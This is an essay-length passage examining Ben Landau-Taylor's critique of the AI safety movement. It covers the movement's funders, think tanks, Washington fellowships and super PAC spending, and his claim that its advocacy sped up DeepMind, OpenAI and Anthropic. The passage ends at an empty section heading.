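# Ben Landau-Taylor's critique of the AI safety movement's institutions, funders and influence in Washington

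## Who Landau-Taylor is and what he argues

Ben Landau-Taylor writes about industry and institutions and is a critic of the AI safety movement, the loose coalition of researchers, funders, think tanks and campaigners who fear that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct. He thinks the movement has won real power and uses it in ways that defeat its own aims. He makes his main case in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in the magazine Palladium dated 31 January 2025. He later replied to critics on his blog and returned to the subject in a second Palladium essay in April 2026.

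### A former insider

When the first essay came out, Landau-Taylor worked at Bismarck Analysis, a research and consulting firm that studies how institutions function. By October 2025 he was running Ammonite Inscription Company, which preserves present-day writing for the distant future. Palladium lists eleven essays by him between February 2020 and October 2026, only two about AI. His background shapes the critique. He says he has nothing useful to add to what he has already said about whether AI will kill everyone, and he focuses mostly on how movements gain power and how governments respond to new technology.

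Landau-Taylor was once involved in the movement he criticises. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, posted the opening of the essay there for discussion. Pace disagreed strongly with many parts of it but could not easily recall a better essay by an outsider, and he hoped readers would look in it for ways to improve the movement's strategy. Another reader pointed out that Landau-Taylor had moved in the same circles for years. Landau-Taylor agreed, saying he had been "properly a member" of LessWrong from 2012 to about 2016, had done a lot of community organising, and still had friends there. He added that he could write the history only because he had watched the movement develop and taken part in its early stages.

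Landau-Taylor witnessed the movement's early years firsthand. He recalls asking leaders of the community in 2013 whether their publicity might speed up the research they feared. For the grants, think tanks and government posts of the 2020s, he relies on the public record, as an outside observer would.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and the extinction argument

Landau-Taylor belonged to a community that calls itself Rationalist, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong with the stated aim of "refining the art of human rationality". He recalls that AI was a secondary topic in those essays, well behind techniques for thinking better. Yudkowsky also had an institute devoted to AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the Wikipedia article *Rationalist community*, the Rationalists became a major force in Silicon Valley in the 2010s,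 and founders including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz gave money to their institutions or otherwise backed their leading figures.

Effective altruism is a separate movement with many of the same people in it. Its members try to do the most good per dollar or per career. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, describes it as urging relatively affluent people to give generously and to test their choices for impartiality and cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy has been the movement's largest source of money for AI safety work. According to *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* in the London Review of Books, it began as a collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

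In Landau-Taylor's account, one argument unites these people. More intelligent beings outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted the mastodon. Computers already beat humans in some narrow areas, and researchers are on course to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think as broadly as the ablest people, and then superintelligence, which is far abler than any of them. (He warns that people also use "AGI" for much less capable systems, even chatbots that usually get their facts right.) A superintelligence will pursue whatever goals it has, and humanity will flourish if its makers have aligned those goals with human values. The movement thinks it far more likely that they will fail to do so and that the machine will eliminate humanity while remaking the world.

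Landau-Taylor finds six premises in this:

1. Superintelligent AGI is philosophically possible, and practical to build.
2. It would be more or less all-powerful from a human point of view.
3. It would be "unfriendly" to humanity by default.
4. A very difficult engineering programme could align it with human values.
5. Current methods of research and development can produce it.
6. Recent chatbot-style AI is a major step on the way.

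He grades these premises from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven". He does not say which premise gets which grade, but the rest of the essay gives a fair idea. He accepts that there are internally consistent arguments for the possibility of AGI, and he thinks the arguments for its danger are more than strong enough to justify technical research. But he holds that nobody has a sound argument for when AGI will arrive, and that the movement's "timelines", its estimates of the date, rest on the intuitions of those technologists who happen to agree with it. He is presumably most doubtful of the premises about current methods and chatbots, which are also the ones that events since January 2025 bear on most directly.

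The second essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 22 April 2026), mostly elaborates on that doubt. He presents AI as the latest in a series of technological apocalypses that the Western public has expected since the First World War, including nuclear war, overpopulation, resource exhaustion and global warming. In his account, each begins with intellectuals who show, soundly enough, that some process would destroy civilisation if it ran to its extreme. Vivid scenarios set within a decade or two follow, based on looser assumptions and with caveats that journalists and activists drop. The public waits twenty or thirty years, then loses interest. He sees the same jump from "possible" to "soon" in AI forecasts. One of his examples is a long 2020 analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who assumed what she called a "relatively unrealistic path" to transformative AI because it was simpler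 to analyse.

History of this kind is weak evidence on its own, as he partly concedes when he says readers should judge each prediction on its technical merits. Past false alarms are a good reason to demand a complete argument before believing the next prediction, but they are little evidence about any particular machine. Any past predictions of human extinction must also have been false alarms, since nobody would have survived a correct one. He gives only one sentence to his own judgement that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to ending civilisation, and he does not examine what AI systems could do by then.

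### Whom he calls AI Doomers

Landau-Taylor calls the people who accept the extinction argument "AI Doomers". He concedes that the label is rude and that their opponents coined it, but says he uses it because no other short name is clear. He applies it to the Rationalists, effective altruists, and lobbying and campaign groups including Pause AI, the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Safe AI Forum and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

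Landau-Taylor distinguishes the AI Doomers from AI's other opponents. He thinks people who worry about misinformation and algorithmic bias want, in practice, to have chatbots censored. Hollywood unions, he says, oppose generative AI for the same reason dockworkers oppose automated ports. He compares critics of "AI slop", the flood of low-quality machine-made content, to the moralists who once attacked novels and comic books, though he has some sympathy for them. He reports that the AI Doomers' own attitudes toward these groups range from contempt to alliances of convenience. One LessWrong reader marked as bad faith both his description of the people worried about bias and his remark that all these factions want to "cripple" AI through regulation. The complaint is fair at least about the bias critics, since he gives no evidence for his reading of their motives. However, his argument about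 the AI safety movement requires only that the groups have different concerns.

The label matters to him because he thinks the movement keeps losing its names. By his account, its members first called their cause "AI safety". People with smaller worries than extinction adopted the phrase to borrow the movement's intellectual authority, so the movement switched to "AI alignment", which outsiders also adopted. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", a name outsiders were unlikely to take, but few people in the movement wanted to use it. Landau-Taylor sees this as a small example of a larger weakness, that a movement without a party line cannot stop opportunists from taking what it has built.

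LessWrong readers disagreed about Landau-Taylor's claim that the movement had abandoned the term "AI safety" for "AI alignment". One thought it was wrong. Another, who had taken part in the discussions, defended it as a reasonable summary of what happened around 2015 and 2016, and remembered later conversations in which people gave up on "AI alignment" as well. A third said "AI safety" was still widely used in 2025, since it also covers governance and methods of controlling unaligned AI systems. The defender granted this but called it a recent revival. The comments support Landau-Taylor's account of the 2010s but not his account of the present. His own list also suggests that the term is still in use, since two of the organisations on it have "AI safety" or "safe AI" in their names.

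A PauseAI organiser objected to "doomer" for a different reason. The word suggests someone who expects humanity to fail and die, whereas many people in the movement believe only that extinction is a real risk if nobody acts.

A more damaging complaint is that there is no single movement to criticise. One LessWrong reader thought that talk of a singular AI doomer movement mostly helped Landau-Taylor keep feeling superior. This reader said that more and more people were waking up to AI, and that of course their reactions would not add up to one plan. Another said that most of the policy organisations were not working towards a pause, and that they wanted openness about AI development, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, while some wanted to slow China down. Critics from the opposite camp have had the same difficulty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote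 *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to people who say that the work of their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world, and they complained of finding "no single text that unifies the AI safety community".

Landau-Taylor would agree with much of this. He writes that the coalition has no agreed platform, that its members "vehemently disagree" about solutions, and that they are united more by a sense that something must be done than by any idea of what to do. But he also writes about the AI Doomers' track record and own goals as if they were a single actor. If one donor backs an AI company, and a campaigner who always opposed that company later asks for a pause, neither has undermined his own efforts. How far the charge holds therefore depends on how often the same people and money turn up on both sides, which has to be checked case by case.

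### The argument in three steps

In his 2025 essay, Landau-Taylor argues that the AI safety movement has gained power, that its advocacy speeds up AI, and that the delay it seeks would not help.

Landau-Taylor comes close to admiring the AI safety movement's skill at gaining power. He writes that organised young ideologues with the right skills frequently succeed when they work at gaining power for decades, and that those in AI safety have done very well, with billions of dollars in grants and allies in government. He objects to what they do with that power. In a broader essay on donors and activists, *Why the New Leisure Class Enjoys Activism and Philanthropy* (2025), he writes that activists who live on philanthropic money "govern, in the most literal sense". But he mentions neither AI nor effective altruism there, so it would be a stretch to read the essay as further criticism of the AI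 safety movement.

Second, he argues that by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful, the safety movement itself inspired the founders of OpenAI and other leading laboratories to try to build it. Its members are now taking the same message to governments. He expects Washington to respond as he thinks it has responded to every powerful new technology for a century, by organising the research itself, most likely through the military.

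Landau-Taylor also argues that slowing AI down, or "buying time", helps only if somebody uses the time well, and he cannot see who would. He thinks American government is becoming less competent with each decade. The movement has no agreed policy to carry out, and by his account its members have quietly dropped their old belief that they were wiser or more benevolent than other people. He makes a partial exception for Yudkowsky, who would halt AI development until science can produce much more intelligent humans to resume it. Landau-Taylor considers this a terrible plan and nearly impossible to carry out, but allows that its conclusion follows from its premises. He advises anyone who fears AI to repair institutions of all kinds, so that they are in better shape if AGI ever arrives.

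He means all this to hold even if the extinction argument is right. If all six premises are true, he says, the movement's political strategy is still "hopelessly confused and cannot possibly work". So a reader who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone can't dismiss him merely as someone who doesn't believe in the danger.

The date of AGI's arrival is not among the six premises, but timing does enter his case against delay, part of which is that nobody knows whether a delay would push AGI into a better period or a worse one. One LessWrong reader found that his views on timing distracted from the central point. His answer to people who are convinced that AGI is near is that if he shared their view, he would want it sooner, before institutions decay any further.

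Readers can also accept one step of Landau-Taylor's argument and reject the next. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, agreed that the movement had achieved the exact opposite of its goals by setting off an arms race, and blamed its leaders' poor decisions for much of this, but still thought AI worth slowing down. These views are consistent, because people who helped start a race by mistake may still be right to want it slowed.

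## The money, think tanks and government posts he describes

The first step of Landau-Taylor's argument is that the AI safety movement has gained power, which he supports with a few names and sums of money. Most of these are accurate, but he overstates what one married couple controls and omits some of the largest payments, which went to think tanks.

### Karnofsky, Amodei and control of Anthropic

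His main example is the household of Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei. He says it has overseen billions of dollars in donations through GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, including "approximately all funding" for effective altruist organisations. He adds that it "separately controls Anthropic", which makes the Claude models.

Karnofsky does have family ties to Anthropic, as the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and was once a roommate of Daniela's brother Dario, who runs Anthropic. But the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna. Specialist staff at the funder recommend the grants, and Good Ventures supplies the money. Karnofsky had also stepped back from the funder before the essay appeared.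 He was already its former chief executive in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, though he still directed its AI strategy. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, the month of the essay, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

The phrase "approximately all funding" doesn't fit the rest of the essay either. Landau-Taylor names Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the movement's second-largest donor until his arrest in 2022.

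Control of Anthropic became easier to check in late 2026, when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders.

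Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, so she has a lot of influence, but she cannot cast the founders' vote alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that with the employees' support they can overrule the trust. Seven founders, two of them siblings, control Anthropic in 2026. However, the founders' special share came with the public offering, so it does not show who controlled the company in January 2025.

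### Jason Matheny and RAND

Landau-Taylor next points to Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist who became head of RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government. He writes that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in 2023 for "AI governance" work, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy's public record of the grant, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, gives the same sum and condition. But the money went to more than AI. Open Philanthropy reports that Matheny divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund on emerging technology and security.

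It was also one of many gifts. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a tally of American tax filings, lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024. That is nearly four fifths of all the grants to RAND in the tally between 2020 and 2024, though the tally leaves out RAND's government contracts. The gifts continued after the essay. RAND received another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, and a three-year, $10 million grant that September to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

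Landau-Taylor does not mention Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Matheny was the founding director. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The $97 million total is about nine times the grant he cites.

Landau-Taylor is right that Matheny, the head of RAND, was briefly an Anthropic trustee. Matheny joined the trust in September 2023 and left within months to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. But the overlap was closer than Landau-Taylor describes. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the $10.5 million gift to RAND for Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four directors in October 2023, when the gift was awarded and Matheny was a trustee.

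Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND's spokesman called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Both answers address personal gain, but not the worry that a few like-minded people were funding, advising and overseeing one another.

Some overlap remains in 2026. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The chair, Neil Shah, is a former managing director of GiveWell. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, another think tank that has taken Open Philanthropy money to study AI risk. The other two, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, have no obvious link to the movement.

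Some evidence suggests that the money did not dictate RAND's findings. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that AI models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Still, a funder can influence policy just by choosing which questions to fund, and both papers were about catastrophic risk.

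### Policy groups and state bills

Landau-Taylor's claim that Open Philanthropy gave about $15 million to small AI policy organisations in 2024 is harder to check, because he does not say which grants he added up. It is plausible, since Politico reported a single grant of $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety in late 2022.

The lobbying and campaign groups he names do not all depend on one donor, and they work in different ways. PauseAI has had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grantmaker close to the Rationalists. Its American branch organises volunteers in more than 15 local groups to press their representatives. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a large professional staff in Washington and covers AI's present harms as well as its extreme risks.

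Evidence supports Landau-Taylor's claim that such groups help write state laws. In California, where outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, the campaign group Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Another group, the Secure AI Project, co-sponsored its successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025. The Secure AI Project also worked closely with Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, on that state's RAISE Act. This is ordinary lobbying, and legislators still had to vote for the bills, but the groups did influence the text.

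### Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Landau-Taylor also writes that members of the movement are "staffing key positions" in the American and British governments. The most detailed evidence for the claim about the American government is Politico's October 2023 investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, and it pays the salaries of technology fellows in Washington.

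Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had three chief allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees central to AI rules.

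The legal basis for the arrangement was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal agencies. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on them since.

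Two ethics specialists objected. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only looked independent.

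Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also promised ideological diversity.

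The senators' offices answered for the fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides supervised his fellow, and Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said that Young's fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Politico showed that the fellows had access and that some appeared to be helping to write bills, but not that they changed any bill. Still, Zwetsloot's own defence gives a reason to think they mattered. He said Congress badly lacked technical staff, and an office with only one AI expert is likely to rely on that person.

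This account describes Washington in the autumn of 2023, under a different president and Senate leadership, and the fellowships ran for limited terms. It is unclear how many such fellows hold posts in 2026. Berger and Oehlsen still list fellowships that lead to jobs in government offices among their organisation's main tools. But the White House has turned hostile, and the movement's name is now a liability there. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

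### Private money and public accountability

Critics such as Skaggs, not Landau-Taylor, complain that private donors are shaping public policy without answering to the public. The complaint is natural given the movement's structure. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe it as an elite-led project with close ties to its major donors, unlike the mass movements over climate change and animal welfare. A think tank with one dominant donor has to keep that donor's support rather than the support of members that a mass movement needs.

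Coefficient Giving discloses more about its grants than its critics might expect. Longterm Wiki reproduces records of more than 2,600 of them, and anyone can look up what RAND received and who recommended it. The disclosure is incomplete, as Levine's silence about Horizon shows, but it is better than the disclosure of some of the industry's political spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), an industry campaign network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that the practice breaks federal disclosure rules.

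Not every AI safety group has been well funded. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict AI safety legislation, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it, but Open Philanthropy listed no grant to it. Former staff admitted that it had hired too quickly and lost two founding members early, but they also blamed funders who preferred research to lobbying. One rough estimate from 2025 put spending on direct lobbying at about $20 million a year, or about 2.5% of all AI safety spending.

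The closure suggests that no one person or group directs the movement. Some effective altruists saw a less flattering explanation, that a funder with friends, relatives and investments at AI companies is slow to pay for pressure on those companies. They did not accuse anyone of greed, and the centre's own failings may fully explain the closure, but the suspicion has spread. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies.

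Much larger sums went directly into politics in the 2026 midterm elections, when two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited money if they stay independent of candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, started with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition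 that the money not be spent on elections.

The table sets these sums beside the movement's policy grants. They cover different periods and purposes, so they show only the rough scale.

| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 | Politico |
| Good Ventures to RAND | $39.3 million | 2023–2024 | Grantable |
| Open Philanthropy to small AI policy groups | about $15 million | 2024 | Landau-Taylor |
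| Leading the Future's initial funds | about $100 million | August 2025 | Stan |
| AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate races, both camps | $79 million | 2026 elections | Stan |

The industry's total depends on whether Anthropic counts as part of it. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter election finance rules, counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre includes Anthropic in the industry, while Landau-Taylor treats the company as one of the movement's conquests. On his view, the movement can now match the industry's spending in a single race. If Anthropic is counted as the centre counts it, much of the money on both sides comes from AI companies and their investors.

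The safety side outspent its opponents in the most expensive contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Stan reported that Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores and that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. The spending drew attention, but neither side could rely on it to win elections.

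The contest also undercuts a fear from 2023, when critics told Politico that the movement's favoured rules would entrench both OpenAI and Anthropic. Three years later, OpenAI's president was funding one side of the fight over regulation and Anthropic was backing the other.

Accountability will probably become a bigger question, because the AI safety movement may soon have far richer donors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the company now employs many newly rich people who are effective altruists or sympathetic to effective altruism. Dario Amodei now denies any link to effective altruism, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Before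 the sale, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued the stakes at about $14 billion each, which would make the pledges worth nearly $80 billion. By comparison, Moskovitz's whole fortune was about $19 billion in 2023. Much of the new money may go to other causes, but if even a small part reaches AI policy, the AI safety movement's largest donors could be the founders of a company that it wants governments to regulate.

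## His claim that the movement's advocacy speeds AI up

In the second step of his argument, Landau-Taylor claims that the AI safety movement has sped up the development of the technology it fears. The movement tells influential people that superintelligence is achievable and would be supremely powerful, and some of them conclude that they should build it. They can discount the movement's warning about the danger, or take it as a reason to build superintelligence before somebody less careful does. Landau-Taylor compares the movement to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead. He cites the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence, and predicts that Washington will react as the founders of those companies did.

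### DeepMind's first investors

Landau-Taylor's earliest case is DeepMind, now part of Google, which he says relied on the Rationalists for its early money. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, likewise records that Demis Hassabis met Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. According to Business Insider, Hassabis had spent a year preparing his pitch. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight at a party in Thiel's house. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

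Landau-Taylor overstates the role of the other investor he names, Jaan Tallinn, by calling him critical. Tallinn has said that he took no part in the first round and that his fund joined the second and third, ending up with about 1% of the company.

The connections were real, but Hassabis and his cofounders already believed AGI was worth building and had started DeepMind before they pitched it to Thiel. The movement gave them an introduction and some money at a time when few investors took AGI seriously.

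### OpenAI's founding and the 2017 grant

OpenAI fits his mechanism better. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's arguments inspired its founders, but that the more immediate spur was a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on the importance of AI safety at the conference, and months later both helped found OpenAI.

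Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed part of this in a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had got Altman and many others interested in the subject, and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a man who believed companies like OpenAI would bring about human extinction, so the claim that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else deserves little weight. But Altman helped make the decision to start OpenAI, so his account of Yudkowsky's influence on it is hard to doubt.

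Landau-Taylor is less reliable on the institute's funding. He describes it as funded by Open Philanthropy and created to popularise Yudkowsky's views. Tallinn co-founded it, and Musk gave it $10 million for safety research in January 2015, the month of the conference. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million later that year.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million, and Karnofsky joined the board. The board seat probably mattered more than the money, which was small beside the $1 billion Microsoft later invested. When Karnofsky gave up the seat because of his ties to Anthropic, it went to Helen Toner, an effective altruist who had worked for him. In 2023 she took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. The grant had therefore given the movement a real chance to restrain OpenAI, and the movement wasted it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism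 Forum doubted that Open Philanthropy could have changed much by 2017. The commenter thought OpenAI's creation had already ended a fragile spirit of cooperation among AI researchers, and that even closing the company would not have restored it.

### Anthropic and the recruiting pipeline

Anthropic is the strongest example of this, and Landau-Taylor understates it. He recounts that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to found a rival, citing Rationalist ideas about alignment, and that FTX soon invested $500 million. But several of Anthropic's founders had already sped AI up while at OpenAI.

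In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI systems on human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned from their choices. It needed feedback on less than 1% of its behaviour. Amodei saw this as safety research and wanted to try it on something richer than video games, which required a better language model. He began working with Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who had built the first GPT model.

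The journalist Karen Hao describes what followed in her book on OpenAI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. To train GPT-3, Amodei wanted all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large scale. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and not release the result immediately. OpenAI nevertheless opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta began asking their own companies for similar resources. The training method from 2017 later helped make such models usable as products.

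Here people who cared about safety sped AI up themselves, which is more damaging to the movement than having inspired someone else to do it. The FTX money matters less, because Anthropic could also attract investors with no interest in the movement's ideas, such as Amazon, which later put in $8 billion.

Landau-Taylor also says the movement built a recruiting pipeline for "a substantial fraction of the top research talent" at the labs. By his account, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at their EA Global conferences from 2015. In 2022, leading figures in the movement began to criticise the labs in public, and the practice became contentious but did not fully stop. He doesn't say how many people were recruited, so the size of the effect is unclear.

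People continued to move from the movement to AI labs after his essay appeared. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers service, also kept recommending jobs there. Someone who works on a model's character may do little to make it more powerful, but such hires help the company's reputation. Molly White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* includes a commentary arguing that Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to create a "machine god" while thinking of themselves as people who care about the dangers. The commentary also says that OpenAI lost huge amounts of talent to Anthropic. Such moves intensify competition between labs but do not add to the number of people building AI.

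### The 2013 conversations

Landau-Taylor says the movement could have foreseen this. In 2013, as the Rationalists' campaign to publicise AI risk was taking off, he asked two of their leaders, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, why they expected it to help when it might just as well inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both already knew the argument and said it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. Neither, he says, argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks or seemed especially interested in the question.

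This account rests on Landau-Taylor's memory of private conversations more than a decade earlier, and the other participants might remember them differently. Still, he says that many people made the same prediction and that nobody found it surprising, so he isn't claiming special foresight.

He also admits that he got the form of the race wrong. He had imagined safety researchers racing to AGI against credible foreign projects, as in the Space Race. Instead, American companies competed with each other for profit. For example, Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email, made public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 for people to run on their own computers, partly because this would make it harder for new efforts to get funded. By June 2026, at an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business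 (2026), Hassabis was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, along with rivalry between countries.

The admission weakens his case more than he acknowledges. A company can compete for customers without believing in superintelligence. The movement's ideas help explain why a few people entered the field early, when there was little money in it, but they explain much less well why the race continued once AI products were selling.

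### What would have happened without the movement

Landau-Taylor asks who has accelerated AI more than the AI Doomers, but he never describes how AI would have developed without them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* thought that market forces would eventually produce AGI if it was possible at all, and that the only choice was whether anybody warned the world first, even if doing so sped AI up somewhat. Another commenter believed that OpenAI had sped up AI's arrival.

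Google is the best test, because it had the talent and the money. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and it had owned DeepMind for years. Yet Hao reports that Google's leaders turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, then head of its research division, to pool the company's computing power and train one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also held back until then. Hao concludes that nobody but OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its peculiar ideology and Altman's skill at raising money, would have bet so much on scale so early.

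One critic of Anthropic, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Google's hesitation makes at least some speed-up likely. The movement isn't solely to blame, since Sutskever, Radford and Altman also pushed for scale, and Altman and Microsoft had commercial reasons.

An earlier start may also have had benefits. Christiano has defended the early scaling by arguing that it reduced a "hardware overhang". If AI had developed more slowly, chips would have kept improving, and somebody could later have scaled up much more suddenly, leaving society less time to adapt. He guesses that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed. One objection is that demand from AI companies also leads manufacturers to build more chips, so early scaling adds to the hardware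 it is supposed to use up.

Others in the movement think it matters who leads AI development. One LessWrong commenter was glad to see OpenAI and DeepMind leading, having expected AGI to come from finance or from "blind mercenary orgs like Google, Microsoft, or Facebook". But Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft paid for OpenAI's supercomputer, so two of those three companies still gained influence. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, thought effective altruism's net effect on AI risk was probably positive, but he was highly uncertain and counted its entanglement with Anthropic among the harms.

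On this evidence, the movement probably made powerful language models arrive sooner. Whether that made disaster more likely depends on how much good its people have done inside the labs, which nobody has measured.

### His forecast for Washington

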